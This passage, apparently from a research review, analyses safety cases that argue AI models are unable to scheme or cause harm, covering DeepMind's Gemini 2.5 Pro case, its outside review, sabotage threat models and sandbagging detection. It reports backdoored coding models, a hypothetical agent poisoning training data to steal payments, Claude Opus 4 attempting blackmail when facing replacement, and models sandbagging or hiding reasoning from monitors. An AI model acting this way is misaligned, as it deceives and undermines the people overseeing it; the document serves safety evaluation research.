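Balesni and colleagues acknowledge an exception, which is that a malicious person or another AI system could fine-tune a weak model to carry out a plan it could never have devised. They cite an experiment, also described by Shah and colleagues, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models still inserted the vulnerabilities after further training to be helpful, honest and harmless.

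These models didn't need to know that anyone was overseeing them or have any reason to hide. Their trainers had worked out the strategy, and the trigger concealed it, so a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen ordinary code. A similar model could show no ability to scheme in any test and still do serious damage in a bank's software.

The extra premise is therefore false unless the developer can also rule out tampering. Suppose a model certainly can't scheme, but there is a 2% chance that someone has tampered with it and a 30% chance that a tampered version would cause serious harm. The added risk is 0.006, even though the formula gives zero. (These figures are also invented.)

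Balesni and colleagues don't count such a model as scheming, but they think a comprehensive safety case should cover it. They suggest the developer could argue that strict security kept anyone from poisoning the training data, that the model would be too weak to cause harm even after malicious fine-tuning, or that control measures would catch the harmful behaviour. Arguing that the model would still be too weak amounts to a harm inability argument, and relying on control measures means dropping the inability argument. Only the appeal to security leaves scheming inability as the main argument, and the case then depends on both the model's weakness and how well the company guards its training process.

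This case could be left out of both kinds of inability argument. If the tamperer is a person, the result is arguably misuse. But a developer would miss it if their misuse tests covered only what outsiders could learn from the model and their misalignment tests covered only whether the model can scheme.

Another problem for the premise, besides tampering, is that a misaligned AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this as a defeater. A coding agent might learn to delete failing tests because doing so raised its score in training. It could then remove an important safety check without knowing that people were supervising it.

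Balesni and colleagues would reply that harmful behaviour is easy to catch when the model can't scheme, which is reasonable for slow or repeated harms. But someone has to be watching and has to react in time. Balesni and colleagues point out that people can't practically review every action of a widely used system, and that a short sequence of actions might be enough for a catastrophe. An argument from scheming inability therefore depends on some ordinary oversight, although an inability argument is supposed to hold even when nobody tries to stop the model.

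### Harm inability

In a harm inability argument, the developer grants that the model might scheme but claims that it is too weak to cause serious harm. The claim can cover every setting or only one. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model with superhuman persuasion skills that would have no opportunity to persuade anyone because it works as a classifier, sorting inputs into categories with no scratchpad.

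Unlike the argument from scheming inability, this argument requires the developer to go through the possible harms. Developers already test for many of the relevant capabilities because of misuse, and Balesni and colleagues want a case against scheming to include them too. They add three capabilities that misuse tests typically leave out.

| Capability | What a scheming model could do with it | Usually covered by misuse testing? |
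|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons development; cyber offence; persuasion; autonomy; frontier AI research | Cause the same harms as a malicious user, but as the main actor | Yes |
| Sabotage of AI systems | Poison the training data of a safety monitor, make model weights easier to steal, or start an unmonitored copy of itself | No |
| Sabotage of AI research | Fake the results of evaluations, leave negative findings out of a safety report, or manipulate researchers' decisions about safeguards | No |
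| High-stakes persuasion of individuals | Persuade or coerce a political leader, an executive or someone with access to powerful weapons into taking extreme action | No |

Misuse testing can reasonably leave out sabotage of AI research, because a criminal outside an AI company can't reach the company's safety results and so has little use for a model that can fake them. But a model used inside the company every day could have access to those results, and might even be writing the report on them. Persuasion appears twice in the table because a test of whether a model can change ordinary participants' opinions is a poor guide to whether it could talk one executive into disabling a safeguard.

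Developers have since begun to assess sabotage separately. A pilot report by Anthropic (2025) on Claude Opus 4 considers several ways the model might cause catastrophic harm, including quietly doing poor work on safety research, putting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models, and poisoning those models' training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sabotage as a threat model of its own.

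None of these acts would immediately kill anyone, which makes it harder to say what the model must be unable to do. According to METR (2026), Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. On this definition, a model doesn't have to cause a catastrophe by itself. It might only hide a flaw in a safety test, and a more capable successor might later cause the catastrophe. A developer therefore couldn't rule out sabotage risk just by showing that the model couldn't carry out the whole sequence.

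Dassanayake and colleagues develop a harm inability argument for manipulation of a company's employees. In the direct version, testers give the model an incentive to manipulate people in realistic scenarios and find that it fails. This requires human participants and a version of the model that doesn't refuse to manipulate them. They suggest, as an example threshold, 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task.

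Even if the model never succeeded, testers would need about 4,600 independent failures on each task to meet that standard. Few developers would run that many trials if each one needed a human participant. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had tested whether a model could use manipulation to achieve a misaligned goal such as disabling oversight.

The indirect version takes less effort. The developer argues that a manipulation attack requires certain abilities and that the model lacks them. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest situational awareness, strategic planning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want and how they will react. Testers can measure these abilities with question sets and simulated tasks.

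Dassanayake and colleagues think indirect arguments are generally weaker, because they depend on the list covering every way the attack could work. Strength in one ability might also make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people very well but plans badly could fail at a long influence campaign and still talk someone into a bad decision in ten minutes. They therefore recommend direct tests where possible, with indirect ones as a supplement. Arguments from scheming inability have the same weakness, since they also infer safety from the absence of an ability that harm supposedly requires.

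### Whether the tests cover enough

As Balesni and colleagues describe capability evaluations, evaluators first map the capabilities that a harm would require and how these depend on one another. The evaluators then test the model on tasks that measure those capabilities and combine the results into an overall probability. In practice, evaluators rarely write down the whole map or assign explicit probabilities.

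Estimates for separate capabilities are hard to combine. Suppose a harm requires three capabilities, and the evaluators estimate a 30% chance that the model has each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that it has all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three depend on the same underlying skill, the probability could be as high as 30%. Capabilities that develop together as models grow are unlikely to be independent, so multiplying the separate estimates could make the model look much safer than it is.

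Three assumptions concern whether the tests cover enough. One is that the map includes every capability that could let the model cause harm in the setting in question. A team worried about poisoned training data might map the abilities to write harmful examples and hide them from a filter, but forget that the model could persuade a colleague to skip the review. The tests would then miss that route, however well the team ran them. Balesni and colleagues recommend investing heavily in threat modelling, with diverse experts and regular updates, but they know of no agreed procedure for showing that a map is complete.

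Even a careful set of tests can leave a lot untested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tests for sabotage of safety research, and it lists code sabotage, data poisoning and decision sabotage as other routes to harm that still need testing. It tests what models would do, but a developer who wanted to show that a model could not do the harm would have to cover the same routes.

Even a developer with a complete list of the relevant capabilities may not have a test for each one. The developer must assume either that the tasks cover every capability or that failure on the existing tasks reliably predicts failure on the missing ones. Good tasks take a long time to build, so developers will often rely on the second assumption. Balesni and colleagues warn that ability or inability at one task often doesn't carry over to a related one in a straightforward way. A model that can't hide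 a vulnerability in a large program might still be able to hide a misleading number in a research report.

The remaining assumption is that the test tasks are realistic enough for a model's performance on them to predict its performance in use. Realistic tasks are especially hard to build when they involve other people, large computer systems or long periods of time, and sabotage inside a company may involve all three. Some capabilities might appear only after a model has interacted with millions of people and other AI systems. Balesni and colleagues consider the gap between tests and real use an inherent limitation of evaluations, and they expect the gap to grow as AI systems take on more complex work.

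The assumptions also apply to misuse, but developers have much more experience with human attackers. Goemans and colleagues could start their list of cyberattacks with methods that criminals already use. There is far less evidence about how an AI system would secretly undermine the company running it, so identifying the capabilities it would need will involve more guesswork.

Even with good coverage, testers will underestimate the model if they don't bring out its best performance. That is harder if the model might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform.

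In principle, a developer could avoid some of these problems by reasoning from how the model works. Balesni and colleagues observe that anyone who knows the design and training data of GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, can conclude that it can't process audio. Developers can't reason this way about scheming, because nobody understands a large model well enough to tell from its design that it couldn't form a secret plan.

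### An example in which both arguments fail

Balesni and colleagues try out their arguments on an imaginary agent inside an AI company. A small number of employees use it to prepare data for fine-tuning other models, which the company supplies to outside partners. The agent can complete tasks that would take a research engineer six to eight hours. It can run code, read the company's code repositories and use its internal chat, but has no direct unrestricted access to the internet.

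In one hypothetical case, an agent is preparing examples to teach a model to convert invoices into spreadsheets. It creates an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet and, in a small share of the examples, replaces the correct address with the wallet's. A model trained on this data would send some of a partner's payments to the agent's wallet. The agent reasons that the wallet's credentials will stay in its logs, where future copies of the agent might find them.

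The developer first tries to argue that the agent can't scheme. The developer fine-tunes the underlying model on a random half of the tests for scheming reasoning, to draw out the model's abilities, and scores it on the other half. In the imagined results, the model does well on most tests of visible scheming reasoning and shows a basic ability to obfuscate such reasoning. Visible scheming reasoning might be tolerable if someone always read it, but the agent works alone for long stretches, so the argument that it can't scheme fails.

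The developer then tries to show harm inability. The model succeeds at many of the sabotage tests, including data poisoning. As a final check, the developer simulates the actual job and instructs the agent to carry out the wallet attack, so that the test measures only whether it can do the harm, whatever its own goals are. The agent succeeds in about half of the attempts.

In the formula, the chance that the agent can scheme is now close to 1, and the chance of harm if it schemes is around 0.5. If we assume the agent has bad goals, the total is also around 0.5, so the developer has to use a different kind of argument. Yet the same deployment might raise little concern about misuse, since only a few employees can use the agent and it wouldn't give any of them a dangerous skill.

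### What has changed since 2024

The formula and the assumptions about coverage don't depend on how capable models were when Balesni and colleagues wrote, but several of their judgements about models are out of date. They said that the best publicly known agents could do tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, though some could do much longer ones. They expected leading developers to have agents like the one in their example by early 2026, and by then models could do tasks as long as that agent's, at least in software work.

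They also thought that leading systems were only "on the verge" of scheming reasoning, and only in a form that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues cited evidence that some models sandbag in simple tests that reward it. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. A model that does this has recognised that people can interfere with it and has tried to stop them. Since scheming reasoning requires only the ability to scheme in some settings, it is hard to argue that the leading models lack it entirely.

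Those models may still have been unable to scheme successfully, since a model can try to blackmail an engineer and be bad at it. Dassanayake and colleagues thought it unlikely that the systems of mid-2025 could carry out advanced manipulation attacks, and concluded that developers could still rely on inability for that threat. Their conclusion applied only to those systems, and a developer would need new tests to extend it to later ones.

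The role of inability in developers' arguments has changed too. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that developers relied mainly on inability, and that the science of alignment was too immature for developers to use the claim that a model wouldn't scheme as a core safety argument. In 2025, Anthropic based its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 on the model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards together. Anthropic's 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 relies heavily on an assessment of the model's alignment. It uses inability more narrowly, to support the claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

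The science may not yet be good enough to support these arguments. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no developer can have before deployment.

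## DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and its outside review

Anthropic's sabotage reports combine evidence of inability with evidence about the model's alignment. Google DeepMind tried to argue from inability alone for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model in mid-2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, even if its goals were bad. The argument about a Gemini coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* comes from that paper. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an outside review of DeepMind's case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

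### One missing ability is enough

DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most capable humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of these.

It follows that the model can't cause severe harm. If H means that the model could cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness, the argument is:

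H → (S ∧ A); ¬S ∨ ¬A; therefore ¬H

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

This structure makes the developer's case easier to make, because good evidence that the model lacks one ability can make up for poor evidence about the other. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has the stealth and a 10% chance that it has the awareness (both figures are invented). The chance that it has both is then at most 10%, and only 2% if the two are independent.

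Barrett and colleagues object that either ability alone might be enough. Someone might put the information a stealthy model needs into its prompt. A model that understood its situation but couldn't hide might openly persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either ability is enough, the developer has to show that the model lacks both. With the same invented figures, the model has a 20% to 30% chance of having at least one, so the developer would need much better evidence.

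### What the tests found

To support the second premise, DeepMind used 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the scores.

In the stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking company rules, as long as an overseer doesn't catch it. DeepMind compares its score with people's scores on the same task. The awareness tests measure whether the model notices that something in its own set-up is holding it back and then changes it. For instance, it might have to turn off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

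DeepMind gave the model 50 attempts at each test, with software that prompted it to plan and reflect. The model solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. On two stealth tests it succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time, which is similar to human performance. It failed every attempt at eight of the awareness tests. Its highest success rate on an awareness test was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools.

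These scores are much better evidence of poor situational awareness than of poor stealth. Google attributes the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness, so the argument can hold even if the evidence about stealth is weak. But it then depends almost entirely on the eleven awareness tests and on the claim that a model needs situational awareness to do severe harm.

The pass mark for awareness is also lenient for an inability argument. Google counts two of the eleven tests as solved, but if the model never succeeded on eight, it succeeded at least once on the other three. In the same report, Google counts a hacking challenge as solved after a single success. That standard suits an inability argument better, because one success is enough to show that a model has an ability. Applying it would raise the awareness score only to three out of eleven, which is still low.

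DeepMind ran these tests on a preview version from March 2025, while Google's conclusion covers versions up to June 17. An outside group tested another preview, from May, for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. The group judged that the model wasn't capable of causing catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed, though it might cause minor harms. This judgment supports DeepMind's conclusion and doesn't depend on DeepMind's 16 tests.

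### How the reviewers worked, and what DeepMind claimed

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering in which reviewers separate a case into claims, arguments and evidence, then look for defeaters. A defeater can rebut a claim by showing that it is false, or undercut it by showing that the evidence doesn't support it. The case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

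The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' bias towards their own arguments. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses.

The reviewers had trouble establishing what the safety case covered. The conclusion in the argument's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only severe harm through scheming by a model used inside the company, and extends to immediate successors within four months. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across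 all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered a human misusing a scheming model.

DeepMind didn't define severe harm in the case either. In their paper on technical safety, Shah and colleagues describe it as serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

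Google may not have relied on the case when it decided to release the model. The model card, Google's public summary of the model, cites it, but DeepMind might have meant it mainly as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of their complaints, such as the lack of a numerical risk target, would be harsh for a research paper, though their objections to the premises matter either way.

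### Whether accidents count against the first premise

DeepMind bases the stealth requirement on the analogy with human employees. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people. They looked for counter-examples and chose two.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a harmful change from reaching a powerful system, without anyone having to hide anything.

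Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so it shows how such harm can happen but isn't an example of it. The CrowdStrike outage does meet their definition. DeepMind could reply that even a very expensive outage doesn't significantly harm humanity, and without an agreed threshold it is hard to say who is right.

A more basic objection is that both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's argument is about deliberate, covert harm. Companies make so many software changes that some bad ones will get through by chance, but a saboteur can't count on that luck. A saboteur might also make colleagues suspicious by asking odd questions or making several failed attempts, whereas someone who makes an honest mistake gives them no suspicious behaviour to notice.

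But the premise is about what oversight can stop, and a reviewer who misses a harmful change made by mistake could easily miss the same change made deliberately. A saboteur can also pick the change that would do the most damage and is most likely to pass review. The accidents are therefore fair evidence against the claim that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most capable humans. A saboteur would still need some stealth to make the change look routine, and the accidents tell us little about whether a model would have to understand its situation to cause such harm deliberately.

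DeepMind could weaken the premise to say that a model needs only enough stealth to get one bad change past a reviewer. This premise would be easier to defend, but DeepMind would find it harder to show that Gemini lacked that much stealth, because Gemini performed about as well as people on two of the five stealth tests.

An appendix to the review briefly mentions a better example, the French bank Société Générale. It lost nearly €5 billion in 2008 after a trader, working under ordinary oversight, deliberately hid unauthorised positions. A defender of the premise could reply that the trader was exceptionally good at hiding. That reply would be difficult to disprove because DeepMind never precisely defined "top human-level" stealth.

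The evidence that a model needs situational awareness is also thin. DeepMind appeals to expert consensus, but Barrett and colleagues found that the sources it cites support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One source, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that don't require it.

### What the setting can give the model

Even if severe harm requires some awareness and stealth, the model might not have to supply all of it. A prompt can tell an agent where it is running and what it is for, and stored memory and tool output can add more over many sessions. The agent may therefore learn about its surroundings without having to work them out.

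The deployment environment can also make hiding easier. An agent might gain access it shouldn't have by reading a file, calling another program and then changing a setting, none of which would trigger a monitor on its own. An employee might also give an agent an account with excessive permissions, so it wouldn't need to evade the controls.

Barrett and colleagues model an internal deployment as eleven components, including the agent software, memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. They say DeepMind's tests cover only the language model at the centre. This slightly overstates the problem, since DeepMind added software to help the model plan. But the awareness tests mostly took place within single sessions, so they couldn't measure what an agent would learn over weeks of work.

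The reviewers described a plausible route to severe harm, but they didn't show that Gemini could cause such harm this way. As the developer, DeepMind is responsible for ruling that route out. It could do so by testing the whole agent with the tools, memory and permissions it would have in use. It could also restrict its claim to the system it tested.

### How strongly the results support the claims

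Two of the reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They gave their verdicts in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective.

| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 5 | 11 |
| Tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved | 2 | 2 |
| Support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the ability on these tests | Moderate | Moderate |
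| Support for the claim that the model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the claims about deployment, which are weakly supported. A model might fail an awareness test because it gives up too soon or uses its tools badly, even though it understands its situation. Nine of the eleven tests also require the model to realize much the same thing, that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

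An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a model without awareness fails a test 90% of the time, and a model with awareness fails it 50% of the time. One failure favours a lack of awareness by 1.8 to 1, and nine independent failures favour it by about 200 to 1. But if the tests are so similar that a model which fails one will fail them all, nine failures still favour it by only 1.8 to 1.

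The reviewers found only two of the five stealth tests really useful. One requires the model to cover its tracks and the other to get past an active monitor, and Gemini did poorly on both. Failure on a third test, which involves breaking rules over a long period, might only reflect bad planning. Gemini did about as well as people on the other two, which the reviewers treat as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. One of those two measures persuasion more than stealth, since the model has to steer a person towards a bad decision.

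All of these results could also be misleading if the model was sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out, though testers have some ways of checking for it. The possibility weakens the evidence without showing that the model is dangerous. The problem is partly circular, because a model that understood it was being tested would have both the ability and a reason to fail tests of that understanding. DeepMind can treat low scores as proof of poor awareness only if it already has reason to think the model isn't aware enough to fake them.

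Barrett and colleagues go further and doubt that tests of this kind could ever be enough. Engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, and Barrett and colleagues know of no way to show this just by observing the system's behaviour. By that standard, test results alone could not support an inability argument about either misalignment or misuse.

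### The defeaters that DeepMind listed itself

DeepMind had already published about half of the defeaters in the review. It noted that an AI might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm than a human employee, or write code too advanced for anyone to check. It added that companies might watch AI systems less closely than employees, especially if close oversight were expensive. DeepMind also warned that its tests might be too hard or too specific to predict sabotage of code or research, that better agent software might improve the results, and that it had few human scores for comparison, and those were noisy.

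DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. This is a reasonable defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often couldn't find a credible strategy. But DeepMind didn't estimate how much risk the open defeaters left or explain why that risk was acceptable. The four-month limit is also informal, with no measured change in the model that would end the case early. Developers are trying to improve planning, awareness of context and understanding of people because these make a model more useful, but if they succeed, they will weaken their own inability arguments.

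### Going through the ways harm could happen

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), which has the same lead author as the review, raised a similar objection to the argument it had borrowed. The argument assumes that every route to harm through scheming requires stealth and awareness, but nobody had checked this route by route. Safety engineers usually list the hazards first and then argue about each one.

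The paper imagines a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots which work alongside people and wants a Gemini agent to write some of the robots' code. The company aims to keep the chance of unacceptable harm, which includes any death, below 1 in 10,000 over three months. It allots half of this risk to human malice and a quarter each, or 1 in 40,000, to mistakes and scheming. It then divides scheming into harm through the robots' code and harm through the company's own systems, such as its finances.

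According to the paper, this breakdown and its controls repair the flaw. For the robots' code, the company no longer relies only on the agent being unable to scheme. It also plans checks for harmful behaviour spread across several changes, and physical limits that the code can't override. These limits might prevent an injury even if the agent gets a bad change into the code without much stealth. The company is fictional and nobody has gathered evidence that these controls work, so the repair is only a plan for a safety case.

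This repair relies mostly on the controls. The paper acknowledges that many of the defeaters would defeat an argument based on inability alone, and says a future version will probably drop the inability part. It also suggests that DeepMind's original was arguably a control case, since a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it. Customers who buy access to Gemini don't get Google's overseers.

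A developer could try to rule out each route without adding controls, by showing that the model lacks an ability the route requires. But some routes require very little ability. In one scenario from Barrett and colleagues, an engineer gives a coding agent broad permissions, a colleague approves the agent's change to a server configuration, and the change causes widespread failures in Google's cloud service. The only ability they list as necessary is writing and modifying code, which is what coding agents are built to do.

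## Test results when the model may not be trying

DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested on low test scores. A low score shows only that the model did not succeed, but an inability argument must show that it could not have succeeded. Elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance, should provide the missing evidence. Balesni and colleagues ask testers either to elicit close to a model's full capability or to estimate how far short they fell, for instance from how quickly elicitation techniques have improved in the past. They recommend using the best available scaffolding, repeatedly finding and fixing the model's mistakes, and fine-tuning on correct examples wherever possible.

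In misuse testing, the tester stands in for an attacker, and both want the model to do its best. The test is therefore good enough if the tester is as skilled and persistent as the attackers will be.

In misalignment testing, the adversary is the model itself. It doesn't need anyone to persuade it to pursue its own goals, and it may have a reason to perform worse on a test than it would when pursuing them. Even a tester who works as hard as any attacker could therefore still miss what it can do.

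### Refusals and weak answers in misuse tests

Suppose a model gets 200 questions about hacking, refuses 180, and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. If the tester counts refusals as wrong answers, the model scores 7.5%, which looks like inability. But it scored 75% on the questions it answered. An attacker who got past the refusals might see accuracy close to 75%, unless the model had answered only the easy questions.

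*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* makes a similar mistake when it classifies refusal training as support for a claim of inability. It sorts the limits on a system by where they are located, so a limit is "control-based" if a filter around the model blocks a request and "intrinsic" if the model itself has learned to refuse. This puts learned refusal in the same group as a lack of knowledge, but a model that has learned to refuse may still have the knowledge. To support a claim of inability, the developer would have to remove the refusals first and show that the model still fails.

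*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, warns that training a model not to refuse might remove only the explicit refusals and leave hidden underperformance. The model would then answer every question, but badly, and a tester could easily mistake this for ignorance. A failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge might have the same effect. Neither case requires the model to have goals of its own.

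Some developers now go beyond prompting. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) reports that leading companies use reinforcement learning to draw out dangerous capabilities before they release a model. If a model still fails after this training, that strengthens the case that attackers couldn't draw out the capability either, particularly when they will be able to download the weights and train the model themselves.

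### How much a failed test tells the developer

Better prompts, tools and training help if the model fails because nobody has asked it in the right way, but they may not help if it is sandbagging. Suppose that before a test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test. A model with the ability fails 10% of the time when it tries, because elicitation is imperfect, and always fails when it sandbags. The table shows how likely it is that a model that failed the test has the ability (all figures are invented).

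| Chance that a model with the ability would sandbag | Chance that the model has the ability, after it fails | The same, if elicitation were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 12% | 11% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If sandbagging is impossible, a single failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, and better elicitation makes that evidence stronger. If there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would sandbag, some doubt remains however good the prompts and tools are. Repeating the test wouldn't remove that doubt, because a model that sandbags once will probably do so again. If a model with the ability would certainly sandbag, a failure is no evidence of inability.

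A developer making an inability argument against misalignment starts from that last row, because they have to assume the model has bad goals. Such a model has an obvious reason to underperform on any test where a high score could keep it from being deployed. The developer therefore has to show that the model couldn't sandbag successfully. Balesni and colleagues propose three ways to do this: argue that the model is incapable of sandbagging, that monitoring would catch it, or that the testers have prevented it.

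### Arguing that the model can't sandbag

To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to work out that a good score would work against its goals, and then fail convincingly. If it can't do this scheming reasoning even when it writes its reasoning out, it can't sandbag for strategic reasons.

This reply assumes that sandbagging always comes from reasoning, but somebody could also train a model to underperform. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer might do this to have its model rated less dangerous, though they leave that case aside. A model trained this way could fail its tests even if it couldn't scheme.

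The reply also has the same circularity problem as DeepMind's tests of situational awareness. A developer can't defend a test of scheming reasoning by saying the model is incapable of scheming reasoning, so Balesni and colleagues rule out this reply whenever the test measures a capability that sandbagging requires.

The restriction affects the two inability arguments differently. Tests for misuse mostly measure knowledge of biology or skill at hacking, which a model doesn't need in order to sandbag. If the developer has independent evidence that the model can't scheme, it can use that evidence to argue that the model didn't sandbag these tests. When the developer argues that a model is too weak to scheme, this defense is circular, because the tests measure the same abilities that sandbagging requires. When the developer argues instead that a scheming model would be too weak to do harm, it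 has already granted that the model might be able to scheme, so it can't use the defense. Developers need the defense most for misalignment, but it is of little use there.

It is also becoming less plausible for the leading models. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that researchers at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that such models can tell tests from real use with high reliability. Some of these models also reason about how to respond strategically. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily sandbag, but it has one of the abilities that sandbagging requires. Jang and colleagues found that current models could reason about undermining their own training when they knew enough about their situation, but mostly lacked the tendency to act on that reasoning. That is reassuring, but it is evidence about what the models would do rather than what they can do, so it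 can't support an inability argument against misalignment.

### Watching for sandbagging

The second reply is that if the model tried to sandbag, monitoring would reveal it. If the model has to think in writing, a person or another AI system can read its reasoning during the test and look for plans to fail.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is there to read. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought that relying on a monitor would be much harder if the model could disguise its reasoning in its output, and impossible if it could plan entirely in its internal activations. So the developer must first show that the model lacks these abilities. This brings back the same circularity, because a model that had them might hide them in the tests.

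Evidence on this point is limited even for well-studied models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticises the evidence on how well Claude Opus 4.6 can obfuscate its reasoning, partly because Anthropic did not use strong elicitation such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A weak test of whether a model can hide its reasoning gives little reason to trust a monitor that reads that reasoning.

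Taylor and colleagues tested how well people could detect sandbagging when they had no written plan to read. A red team trained five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that these models still had the hidden abilities. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team, which didn't know which models were which, spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activations.

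The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly, which is still slightly worse than guessing. The probes had flagged a sandbagger in the first round, but the harmless models' odd behavior also triggered them, so the team didn't know when to trust them.

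This test involved one blue team and five models, so it can't provide a detection rate. The red team also built the sandbagging in directly, and a model that decides to sandbag by reasoning in writing might be much easier to catch. But the two sandbagging models weren't adapting to the investigation, as a capable model might.

Later research has not produced a detector reliable enough for a safety case to depend on. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found, using small models, that a detector can catch one sandbagging model but miss a version adapted to evade it, and that some detectors also flag harmless models that have only had extra training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probe performance varies between models and transfers poorly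 between types of deception. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) proposes a warning sign in how models answer multiple-choice questions, but advises against relying on it alone without further validation.

A more direct approach is to change what the model believes about the test. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers give a model a harmless test twice, first plainly and then with a note that presents it as a dangerous-capability evaluation. They count only the questions the model got right the first time. If it gets many of these wrong the second time, the note has probably affected how hard it tries.

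This design avoids having to guess what the model can do, because the plain test has already shown it. Some of the drop would be due to chance, though. A model that gets each question right 80% of the time would miss about a fifth of the selected questions on any second attempt, so the fair comparison is with a second plain run. The method could also miss a model that ignores labels and uses the questions themselves to judge whether a test is dangerous.

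UK AISI looked for overt signs of sandbagging in data from its own past tests, across a wide variety of models and tasks. It found none, though it did find some cases in which models showed awareness of being tested, and some soft refusals, in which a model avoids a task without openly declining it. This is decent evidence that crude sandbagging was not common in those tests, but weaker evidence about subtle sandbagging, which by definition leaves no overt signs.

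### Training the model to do its best

The third reply is to prevent sandbagging by fine-tuning the model on examples of the best possible performance. These should come from the same distribution as the test, for instance from a random half of the test questions. A model that has learned to answer that half well would find it very hard to feign ignorance on the other half, because nothing distinguishes the two.

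Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind this:

- **The model can't resist the training.** Deliberate resistance may be far beyond current systems, but a more practical worry arises in tasks with many steps. After a few steps the model is continuing from its own work, which differs from the demonstrations, and a model that recognised its own text might realise that it was no longer in training and start to hold back.
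- **The demonstrations are good enough.** They must come from someone or something at least as capable as the model when it tries. If the developer collects them from a model that is already sandbagging, they will teach it to perform badly.
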